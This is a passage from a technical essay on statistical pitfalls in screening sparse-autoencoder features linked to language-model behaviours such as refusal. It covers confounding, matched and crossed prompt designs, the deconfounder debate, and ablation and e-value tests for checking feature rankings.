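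Suppose reasoning makes a model write "wait", and feature C responds to that word. Its marginal effect of 0.60 is now a real consequence of reasoning, but the correction still reduces it to 0 because the activation matrix is the same as in the confounded case. The uncorrected list is better for detecting reasoning in ordinary text, where C can be used, but finding features that track reasoning apart from its vocabulary requires the corrected list.

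Adjusting for a consequence can also create an association where none existed, much as the principal components did in the work of Dahl and colleagues. Suppose the length of the model's answer follows

length = detail − refusal + noise,

where the detail in the request is unrelated to refusal, refusal is coded +1 or −1, and detail and noise both have variance 1. If a refused and an answered request receive replies of equal length, the refused one was probably more detailed, since refusing shortened its reply. A feature that tracks only the detail in the request therefore gets a coefficient of 0.5 for refusal once the regression includes answer length. Without answer length, the coefficient is 0.

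Surrogate variables can contain such consequences unnoticed. The paper on *eUTOPIA*, a program for preparing gene data, advises researchers to inspect these variables before adjusting for them, because they may represent biological subtypes as well as batches. In the paper's example, the three surrogate variables were associated with slide, operator, date and other recorded batch variables, so it was reasonable to remove them. For prompts, researchers should check whether the property was fixed before the model began to respond. A researcher who reads the activations at the end of the prompt and adjusts only for properties of the prompt avoids adjusting for consequences of the response. This doesn't settle whether to adjust for a harmful topic, which is fixed in advance but may also be the reason the model refuses.

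### When several features share one concept

The theory assumes that once the regression includes the hidden factors, the remaining noise is independent across features. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements may still be correlated and that explaining all the correlation might take too many factors. In a sparse dictionary, some of the correlation comes from how training divides concepts among features.

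One form is feature splitting. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general. According to *Tree SAE* (2026), enlarging the dictionary makes splitting worse. The other form is feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing wherever a more specific one can fire instead. For example, a feature for female names may fire on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because "Lily" has its own feature.

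One concept can have many features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which a standard dictionary assigned 593 features to the strongest direction at one point in a model, while a dictionary trained end to end assigned it two. Features can also fire together because they belong to the same subject. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found groups of features for sports, clinical studies and family. Features in the same group fire near each other far more often than chance and stay active together while the text stays on the subject.

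Splitting a concept across several features lowers its score. Suppose a feature for weapons fires on 30% of refused prompts and 9% of answered ones, always with activation 1. Its Cohen's d is 0.55. In a larger dictionary, separate features for guns, knives and bombs might each fire on 10% and 3%, with a d of only 0.29. The concept is as strongly associated with refusal as before, but it may drop out of the top 100. Absorption can even reverse the sign of an association. If the refused prompts come from a template about someone called Lily, the feature for female names will be negatively associated with refusal, although both sets mention women equally often.

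The correction can do further damage by treating a family of true hits as a hidden factor. Suppose the family of nine features with loadings of 0.5, which the SVD can just detect in the refusal screen, responds to how dangerous a request is, and each feature has a direct effect of 0.3. If no other feature responds to this pattern, the nine points lie on a line with slope 0.6. Robust regression fits that line, subtracts 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 from each feature, and removes the whole family from the list.

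A researcher can spot families of related features by computing the correlations among the top 100 features before and after the correction. If the 100 fall into 15 tight clusters, the list contains closer to 15 findings than 100. Scoring each cluster as a unit, for example by the sum of its activations, and repeating the screen with a dictionary of a different size also help. The prompts on both sides of the comparison should vary the specific instances of a concept, so that a particular name or weapon doesn't stand in for the behaviour.

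### Matched pairs

The most direct remedy is to give every prompt with the behaviour a twin that differs from it as little as possible. Subtracting the twin's activations gives

Y₁ⱼ − Y₂ⱼ = 2βⱼ + Γⱼ(Z₁ − Z₂) + noise.

If both twins have the same topic, template and length, Z₁ − Z₂ is zero for these factors, so they drop out whether or not anyone recorded them. Removing them this way also doesn't increase the variance. With 200 pairs, the standard error in the five-feature example would be 0.05, compared with 0.0625 with the correction.

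*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses a strict version of this design to study how a model chooses between singular and plural verbs. Its 32,000 prompts combine ten sentence templates with 40 subject words and 20 distractor words, each in the singular and the plural. Making the subject singular or plural determines the correct verb form. The distractor, another noun in the sentence, serves as a control because switching it between singular and plural alters the text about as much without changing the correct verb. All versions have the same number of tokens, with corresponding words in the same positions.

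Twin prompts suit grammar because changing one letter can change the answer. To turn a refused request into an answered one, a researcher has to change its content, so the twins also differ in topic. The label also depends on the model's response. If only a fifth of 5,000 candidate pairs produce one refusal and one answer, the researcher has 1,000 usable pairs, all near the border between what the model refuses and what it answers. Results from these pairs may not hold for blatantly harmful requests.

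Sampling several responses to the same prompt may produce both refusals and answers. The activations at the end of the prompt are identical in both cases, so they can't be used to compare the two. Any difference in activations has to come from the response, where the features may reflect consequences of refusing.

When prompts can't be paired exactly, a researcher can match whole distributions. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and matched each bin with an equal number of chat messages, which gave 1,076 prompts in each set. This balances only length. The matching also covered only these two main sets, so the messages rewritten as benchmark questions were still slightly longer, and the conversational test prompts shorter.

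### Crossing every template with every label

In a crossed design, each template contains the same number of prompts with and without the behaviour. The refusal screen could use 20 templates with 100 refused and 100 answered prompts in each. The correlation between template and label is then exactly zero, so α is zero for the template and for anything that depends only on it, such as layout.

In the five-feature example, the template features C and D have marginal effects of 0 without any correction, while A and B have effects of 0.30 and 0.25. The template should still go into the regression. *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction* shows that in a balanced design, including the batch term does not change the estimated group difference but does affect the residual variance. With 400 prompts and the template included, the z-scores of A and B would be 6.0 and 5.0, compared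 with 4.8 and 4.0 after correcting the confounded data.

When groups are small, assigning equal numbers of each label to each template is safer than assigning them at random, which can leave the groups unbalanced by chance. *Stratified randomization controls better for batch effects in 450K methylation analysis* recommends a balanced layout for studies with fewer than about 100 samples. If some template-label combinations still end up unequal, the researcher should estimate the effects of template and label in one regression. Removing the template effect before testing the label can exaggerate confidence in the result. *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* describes this problem for batch correction.

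The number of templates matters more than the number of prompts in each. Suppose a feature's effect varies from template to template with a standard deviation of 0.2. With five templates, its average effect has a standard error of at least 0.09, however many prompts each contains. With 20 templates, this minimum falls to 0.045. In the refusal screen, the ordinary noise from 4,000 prompts adds only 0.016. Noël calls ignoring this variation the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, a name Herbert Clark introduced in 1973 for treating a sample of words or sentences as if it were the whole language.

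In Noël's results, the correlation between a model's test-awareness score and its size was 0.94, −0.02 and −0.82 for the same four models under three different pairs of framings. A coefficient between 0 and 1 measures how consistently such a study would rank the models. It was 0.018 with one pair of framings and one sample of tasks. Unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.021, but unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541. Noël suggests at least nine pairs for a reliable comparison if the models differ as much as published scores imply, although a stricter calculation requires 56 test framings. These numbers come from ranking four models, so a screen of features would need its own estimate.

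Crossing templates with labels is harder when the model's behaviour determines the label than when the researcher assigns it. Some templates may lead to refusal almost every time, so the researcher has to run many requests to get enough that the model answers. Balancing the templates across refused and answered requests can then make the two groups differ in severity. If the model refuses half the requests in one template and 5% in another, the refused requests from the second will tend to be more extreme.

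Rewriting prompts into new templates can introduce new biases. Not all of the chat messages could sensibly become benchmark questions, so Devbunova had to sort them first, and the rewritten ones are a selected group. The rewriting model also included answers in some of the questions. The probe classified 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these, and 94% to 95% afterwards, so the artefact had been masking part of the problem.

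### Replication on unseen templates

Even a crossed design covers only the templates in it. The usual check is to hold out some prompts at random, but those share their templates with the rest, so a template feature passes easily. The researcher should hold out whole templates instead:

1. Divide the templates into two groups before computing any scores.
2. Rank the features on the first group.
3. Score only the top 100 on the second group.
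4. Report how many keep their sign, and how much of their effect remains.

The verb study goes further and uses separate templates and words for five stages: calibration, feature selection, validation, test and a final confirmation.

Some loss of effect between the first group of templates and the second is normal. If every feature's effect varied across templates with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the first group had five templates, about 100 of 16,384 features with a true average of zero would still reach 0.22 by chance, and their effects would shrink towards zero in the second group. A general signal should weaken only moderately. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested probes for grammatical sentences on types of error that were not in their training data. Excluding all tests on familiar types lowered the share of successful probes by only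 4% at the word where the error occurs and 2% at the end of the sentence. Accuracy was still higher on familiar types, by an average of 14% and 7% respectively.

The held-out templates have to differ enough from the training templates. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, the researchers held out one source of questions at a time, and the probe reached at least 0.90 accuracy on three of the four sources. The same kind of probe scored 0.594 on prompts rewritten to avoid the old wording. The sources may have shared enough phrasing to make the first test easy.

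Replication takes less computation than it seems, because only the top features need new scores, but each held-out template leaves one fewer for the ranking. Replication also can't reveal a confounder that all the templates share. If one person or one language model wrote every prompt, a feature that tracks that writer's habits can replicate perfectly whenever those habits differ between the two labels. A feature that tracks a consequence of the behaviour, such as the word "wait" in reasoning, will also replicate.

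## If features cause the behaviour, how can a ranking be checked?

Gene screens model the label as a cause of the measurements, as when a disease changes gene expression, but in a screen for refusal the features come before the refusal and help produce it. Even a perfect β therefore ranks features by their association with refusal at a fixed value of the hidden factor, and a feature can have a strong association without influencing the reply. Statisticians can estimate influence from observed data, but only under strong assumptions. With a neural network, a researcher can also change a feature and rerun the model.

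### Labels for the input and labels for the output

Some labels describe the text the model reads, such as its language or whether it contains worked reasoning. The text comes before the activations, so the gene model has the causal direction right. A researcher can check such a ranking by changing the text, as Ma and colleagues did when they inserted cue words. Ablation instead tests whether the model uses a feature, and a feature can detect German perfectly even if the model never uses it.

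Refusals, lies and false answers are outputs. For these, a simple model runs from the features to the label:

Xᵢ = θ₁Yᵢ₁ + θ₂Yᵢ₂ + … + γZᵢ + noise.

Here θⱼ is the influence of feature j on the behaviour, and γ is the hidden factor's effect on the behaviour through routes other than the features in the table.

A corrected screen can still rank the features correctly. Suppose each feature is ΓⱼZ plus its own independent noise, with the same noise variance for all. Once the regression includes Z, a feature is associated with the label only through its own noise, so βⱼ is proportional to θⱼ. This proportionality fails when features share variation beyond the hidden factor. If feature F influences refusal and feature G does not, but their noise has a correlation of 0.8, G gets 80% of F's score. Sparse dictionaries contain many such pairs because they often split one concept among several features.

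Guo and colleagues give the extreme case, in which two features always have the same activation but the output depends only on the second. Any score computed only from activations and labels is the same for both, but steering the first doesn't change the output. Such scores can also miss a feature that affects the behaviour. A feature with the same activation on every prompt has no association with refusal, but removing it could change every reply.

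### The deconfounder

Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, proposed a method for estimating the effects of many causes that share hidden confounders. Their example is a film producer who wants to know how much each actor adds to a film's revenue. Genre is a confounder because it affects both the cast and the revenue. Their method, the deconfounder, has three steps:

1. Fit a factor model to the casts alone, for example with a form of principal component analysis. The model gives each film a value, such that the actors' appearances are independent of one another among films with the same value.
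2. Check that the model reproduces the patterns in who appears with whom.
3. Use the estimated value as a substitute for the confounder when estimating the effect of each actor on revenue.

The first step resembles surrogate-variable analysis, but the final regression predicts the outcome from the causes. Wang and Blei suggest using the method in neuroscience, with neurons as the causes and behaviour as the outcome. They assume that any hidden confounder affects more than one cause, because a confounder of a single cause would leave no pattern shared across causes. They consider this weaker than the usual assumption that there are no hidden confounders.

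Ogburn, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2019), in *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"*, reject the central claim. They argue that a variable that makes the causes independent of one another need not make them independent of whatever else determines the outcome. They give an example in *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020). Two causes are independent coin flips, and a hidden trait that determines the outcome equals 1 when the flips differ and 0 when they match. The two flips together determine the trait, but neither flip alone is related to the other flip or to the trait, so a factor model detects nothing to adjust for.

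Wang and Blei (2019) maintain that their premise is correct in a reply with the same title as their paper. Their theorems require the causes to determine the substitute confounder exactly, which happens in the limit of very many causes. They argue that this condition rules out the problem cases in the 2019 comment. They also acknowledge that the method reduces bias but increases variance.

Ogburn and colleagues argue that this condition creates a new problem, because if the causes determine the confounder, nobody can vary the causes while holding the confounder fixed. They compare this to asking for the average outcome when A is 1 and A² is 10. In an April 2020 update, they accept that a further set of assumptions from Wang and Blei is enough to control for confounding, but say that the original theorems about effects do not hold under those assumptions.

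Both sides agree that the method is unsuitable when the causes affect one another. Ogburn and colleagues give the example of neurons, since one neuron can make another fire. Features from a single layer of a language model avoid this problem because the network computes them in parallel, but a screen that pools several layers still has it because features in one layer affect those in the next.

### How much more many causes can reveal

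D'Amour (2019) proves a more general limit in *On Multi-Cause Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*. Even if a researcher knew exactly how the hidden variable relates to the causes, the data would not determine the effects without restrictions on the form of the outcome model. The only exception is when there is no confounding.

D'Amour shows with a linear example that even such a restriction may not be enough. The correlations among the features determine their loadings up to a common scale, but not how strongly the factor affects the outcome by other routes. In one numerical case, the data are consistent with effects nearly twice as large as the true ones and with effects of the opposite sign.

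The size of the problem depends on how many features respond to the factor, and how strongly. If the factor and each feature's noise have variance 1, a plain regression of the behaviour on all the features gives each feature the coefficient

θⱼ + γΓⱼ/(1 + ΣΓ²),

where the sum runs over all features. With 100 features that have loadings of 0.8 and γ = 1, the bias is 0.8/65, or 0.012. More features of this kind would make it even smaller. D'Amour considers a different case, in which both the loadings and the effects shrink as the number of features grows. If every loading and every effect is 1/√m for m features, the squared loadings always add up to 1. The regression then overstates every effect by half, whether there are ten features or ten thousand.

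In *Naive Regression Requires Weaker Assumptions than Factor Models to Adjust for Multiple Cause Confounding*, Grimmer, Knox and Stewart (2023) show that the deconfounder's conditions require each confounder to affect infinitely many causes. They prove that plain regression is also unbiased in the limit under those conditions. They also repeated the deconfounder analyses for which data were available, and the deconfounder did not consistently beat plain regression.

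Two other approaches assume that few causes have an effect. *Identifying Effects of Multiple Treatments in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2023) shows that the effects can be identified if at least half of the confounded causes have no effect, even if the researcher doesn't know which ones. In the linear case, this works like the robust line in surrogate-variable correction, but with regression coefficients in place of marginal effects.

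It isn't clear that most features have no influence on a model's output. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, a discovery method selected 230 feature-task pairs in Gemma 2 2B and 457 in Gemma 2 9B. Only 24% of the pairs in the 2B model and 32% in the 9B model had an estimated ablation effect of at most a thousandth of a standard deviation. The share with effects this small may be higher in the whole dictionary, because the method selected features associated with the task.

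Spectral deconfounding, by Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, suits tables with more features than prompts, where plain regression has no unique solution. Bing and colleagues summarise its model as

X = Y(θ + b) + noise,

where θ has few non-zero entries and b is a small disturbance from the hidden factor. The method reduces the strongest patterns in the activation matrix, for example by capping their sizes at the median size, and then runs a regression that favours few non-zero coefficients. The hidden factor contributes mainly to those strong patterns, so this removes most of its influence.

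Spectral deconfounding requires the length of b (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) to be small. The length is 0.12 in the example with 100 loadings of 0.8, but in D'Amour's shrinking case it stays at 0.5 however many features there are. Like the other approaches, the method therefore works best for a strong, widespread factor, and a cue word that moves five features remains a problem.

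### Why complete activations are still not enough

Hidden confounding can affect a feature screen because the table leaves out some of the information in the model's activations. The activations of one layer at all tokens exactly determine a language model's next-word probabilities. If the table held all of these activations, γ would be zero, because no property of the prompt could affect the output by another route. But the table has only one value per feature and prompt, and it omits the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

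Guo and colleagues prove that observation can fail to identify the effects of interventions, even with the complete activations. We can learn from prompts how the output responds to changes in the activations only along directions in which those activations vary. If every prompt starts with the same instruction, the activations at those tokens never change, so the data can't show what would happen if they did. Two networks could therefore agree on every observed prompt but respond in opposite ways to the same intervention.

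In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a 64-token prompt has 262,144 activations, but the differences among 4,000 prompts can span at most 3,999 directions. Intervening on a feature will usually change the activations in a direction at least partly outside that span. Guo and colleagues had at most 11 prompts in each group of comparable test prompts, and for a typical steering intervention, nearly all of the change lay outside the span of the observed differences.

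### Ablation and steering as tests

A researcher who has the model can measure the missing response by ablating the feature. This means subtracting the feature's contribution (its activation times its direction) at every token, leaving the rest of the activations unchanged, and running the model onward from the altered layer. For refusal, the outcome could be the change in the log odds that the reply begins with a refusal. Both runs use the same prompt, so topic, template and length are identical and the researcher doesn't need to match prompts.

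Zero ablation and mean ablation, which sets the feature to its average value, both show whether the model depends on the feature's current activation. Steering can also test a feature on prompts where it is inactive, and it shows whether adding the feature is enough to change the reply.

One ablation on one prompt proves little, because nearly any change to the activations will shift the output slightly. The researcher should repeat the ablation on many prompts and compare it with ablations of random features. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) turns this into three tests for features that detect ungrammatical sentences:

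1. Ablating the features should make ungrammatical sentences more likely, and by more than ablating random features does.
2. It should leave the probability of grammatical sentences almost unchanged.
3. The difference between the two effects should also exceed the difference for random features.

The paper uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the sizes and signs of paired differences. The second and third tests guard against features that affect all kinds of output. For example, ablating a punctuation feature might change refusals, but it might change recipes and poems just as much.

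### Testing many features with e-values

If a researcher ablates hundreds of features, some will pass the test by chance. The researcher may also want to stop early on clear cases and collect more prompts for doubtful ones, but doing so invalidates ordinary p-values. Khera (2026) addresses both problems with e-values in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, a workshop poster at the machine-learning conference ICML.

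An e-value is a measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the feature has no effect. It works like a player's money in a fair game. In a simple version, the researcher starts with 1 unit and ablates the candidate and a comparable control feature on each prompt. The researcher multiplies the money by 1.5 if the candidate has the larger effect and by 0.5 if the control does. A candidate no better than its control wins half the time, so the money doesn't grow on average. A candidate that wins on 80% of prompts would typically turn 1 unit into about 300 after 31 prompts. The researcher can stop at any point, because no stopping rule makes a fair game profitable on average.

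Khera builds a running e-value for each feature from paired ablations and then applies the e-BH procedure, a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values. With m features and a target false discovery rate of q, the procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at least m/(kq). It then counts the first k features as hits.

The guarantee holds however the features depend on one another. Every hit on a list of k has an e-value of at least m/(kq). Each false hit adds 1/k to the share of false hits, and 1/k is at most q/m times that hit's e-value. At most m features have no effect, and each of those has an expected e-value of at most 1, so the expected share of false hits is at most q. Correlations don't matter because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

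Khera first tested the method on a synthetic task where the true features are known. With a 5% target for false discoveries, it made none in ten runs. It found features in proportion to the size of their effects, and because it is so conservative, it may miss weak ones.

The second test used GPT-2 small and the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The method selected six of 89 candidate features at a false discovery rate of 5%. Selecting six required each to have an e-value of at least 297, while selecting only one would have required an e-value of 1,780. Five of the six have published interpretations that fit the task. Model-X knockoffs, the method that Enkhbayar applied to film reviews, selected none on the same data when the copies came from a normal distribution. But knockoffs test whether a feature helps to predict a label,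 so the two methods can disagree without either being wrong.

### Do correlational and causal rankings agree?

Several recent studies compare rankings from activations, or from probes trained on them, with rankings from gradients or interventions. They find little agreement, but some of the comparisons make the disagreement look larger than it is.

Guo and colleagues studied four language models on tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, they found which of the features selected by a discovery method had the largest effect per unit of steering. They then checked how often each of three scores ranked that feature first. The discovery score measures how much a feature contributes to predicting the output. The probe coefficient is the slope of the output on the feature's score at the last token. The gradient estimate is the slope of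 the output inside the model when the feature's direction is added. Choosing at random would have identified the top feature in 3.3 of the 28 cases on average.

| Size of the steering step | Discovery score | Probe coefficient | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 4 of 28 | 2 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| 10 standard deviations | 3 | 2 | 17 |
| Maximum activation | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| 5 × maximum activation | 2 | 3 | 5 |

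The perfect score for small steps is almost guaranteed, because the gradient is by definition the response to a very small step on the same prompts. The low numbers for the other two scores are more informative. Guo and colleagues calculated the probe coefficients among prompts with the same answer and length, so differences in answer or length can't explain the failure. An association corrected for a confounder may therefore still be a poor guide to influence. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since each comparison used few prompts.

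They also used each method to select sets of up to ten features, then ablated those sets on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by correlation in all 28 cases, and than those chosen by class-mean difference, the simplest score in a screen, in 24. In Gemma 2 2B, the gradient and the class-mean difference did equally well on average. The comparison was tilted towards the gradient, because they chose its sets to have a large predicted combined effect. For the other methods, they ranked features by the absolute size of their scores, so those sets could contain features that cancel one another.

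*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) compares two rankings of 16,384 features in Gemma 2 9B, which was told to give false answers to true-or-false questions. One ranked features by how closely their directions aligned with a truth probe, and the other by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

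Tiwari and colleagues then ablated sets of features and counted how often the answer changed. Sixteen features from both lists changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe ranked highly and 1% for random ones. But the alignment score ignores how often a feature is active, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. When they also took activations into account, the 16 selected features changed 17.6% of the answers. Part of the gap therefore comes from measuring association poorly, and a screen that uses activations might do better.

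Agreement was also low for individual neurons. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had five models copy a domain name or IP address from a record in the prompt. They examined attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, and ranked the neurons inside the most important ones. In only one model did the same neuron rank highest by both ablation and information gain, a measure of how well a neuron's activation predicts the label. But the two rankings could differ even if both were perfect, because the label separated prompts about network records from ordinary prompts, while ablation measured the effect on the answer.

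*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separates these two roles. Its input score measures whether a feature fires on the words its direction represents, and its output score measures whether steering the feature makes the model produce those words. Among 6,800 randomly sampled features in two Gemma 2 models, few scored highly on both. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in late ones.

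Dropping features with low output scores improved steering. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, the average score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 at a later layer. The filtered scores are about three times the benchmark's earlier results for sparse autoencoders, but only 1.9 and 1.2 times the unfiltered scores in the same study.

In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) took the top 100 features from several statistical scores, kept the first 50, and replaced the other 50 with random picks from ranks 51 to 150. Over 32 draws, some of the new sets steered Gemma 2 2B better than the original 100. This suggests that the order within ranks 51 to 150 contains little information about steering, but the experiment doesn't test the top 50.

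### What an intervention can miss

An intervention can push the model into a state that no prompt would produce. The model's response then shows how it handles that state, not how the feature normally works. This may be why accuracy fell when Ma and colleagues steered with large steps. Smaller steps and mean ablation reduce this risk. Tiwari and colleagues also checked that the model still answered "True" or "False" after each ablation, and it always did. A refusal screen would need a similar check that replies remain fluent and relevant.

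Other components can also compensate for a missing feature. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied features for individual names in GPT-2, using the same sentence-completion task as Khera. Ablating one of these features reduced the model's preference for that name by an average of 0.67 logits, from a typical 3.71. Yet with 15 such features removed, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts. If two features can fully replace each other, ablating either one alone has no effect, so testing features one at a time would wrongly rule out both.

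To find such pairs, a researcher has to ablate features together. The interaction between two features is

effect of ablating both − effect of ablating the first − effect of ablating the second.

For two perfect substitutes, the last two terms are zero and the interaction equals the full effect. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) measures every subset of 12 selected neurons, which requires 4,096 ablations. Measuring every subset is impossible for a whole dictionary, since 16,384 features already form about 134 million pairs. For attention heads, Kadir and colleagues use a search that needs fewer ablations. They suppress the most important head, then repeatedly add to the suppressed set whichever head causes the largest further drop.

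Even ablating features one at a time takes 65.5 million runs of the model for 16,384 features and 4,000 prompts. Researchers can instead use gradients to estimate the effect of every ablation with one backward pass per prompt. For each feature, they multiply the planned change in activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, then sum over all tokens. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, this estimate had the same sign as the measured effect of a single ablation in 91% to 97% of cases where the measured effect wasn't zero.

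The gradient is less reliable for large changes. On one prompt about the language of Italy, Guo and colleagues ablated two sets of ten features. The gradient predicted that ablating either set would make the right answer more likely, but both ablations made it less likely.

### A two-stage plan

Researchers already commonly screen with a method that needs little compute, then run more demanding tests on a short list. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* ranks neurons by gradient and, in one of its two studies, intervenes on the top 300. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) keeps the 300 features whose firing rates differ most between task and neutral prompts, then discards those that barely change the output when steered. Testing only the top features can show how many of them are false hits, but not how many true hits the screen missed or whether a different ranking would have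 done better.

To find out whether correction improves a ranking, the refusal screen could proceed as follows:

1. Set aside some templates for testing. On the rest, rank the features once without correction and once with it, and take the top 100 from each list.
2. Draw 200 features at random from the remainder of the dictionary.
3. Give every selected feature a control that fires about equally often, as *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) does. Otherwise, features that fire on more tokens will tend to have larger effects simply because ablation changes more of the text.
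4. Ablate each feature and its control on up to 200 test prompts where they fire. The person or program that scores the replies should not know which list a feature came from.
5. Count a feature as a true hit if it changes refusals more than its control does and has little effect on unrelated tasks. Use e-values to decide when the evidence is sufficient.
6. Calculate precision at 100 for both rankings.

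If the two lists share 60 features, the researcher has to test 340 features and their controls. This takes at most 136,000 ablations, about 0.2% of the number needed to test everything.

Only the 40 features unique to each list can show a difference between the rankings. If 30 of the shared features are true hits, and so are 12 of the 40 found only in the uncorrected list and 24 of the 40 found only in the corrected list, the correction raises precision at 100 from 42% to 54%. The difference between 12 and 24 out of 40 is about 2.8 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. A difference between 12 and 18 would be only 1.4 standard errors, and the researcher would need longer lists or several behaviours to tell whether it was real.

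The random sample gives an estimate of how many true hits both rankings missed. If four of the 200 random features are true hits, an estimated 2% of the features outside both lists influence refusal, or roughly 325 features. With so few hits, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 90 to 820 features. The two lists together contain another 66 true hits, which brings the estimated total to about 390. The 54 true hits in the corrected list would be about a seventh of that total.

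The loadings, which measure how strongly each feature responds to the hidden factor, allow a more specific test. If the correction works as intended, ablating the high-loading features it moves down the list should affect refusal less than ablating the features that replace them. If the effects are equally strong, the hidden factor, such as a dangerous topic, may be part of how the model decides to refuse. In that case, the correction has removed real causes from the list.
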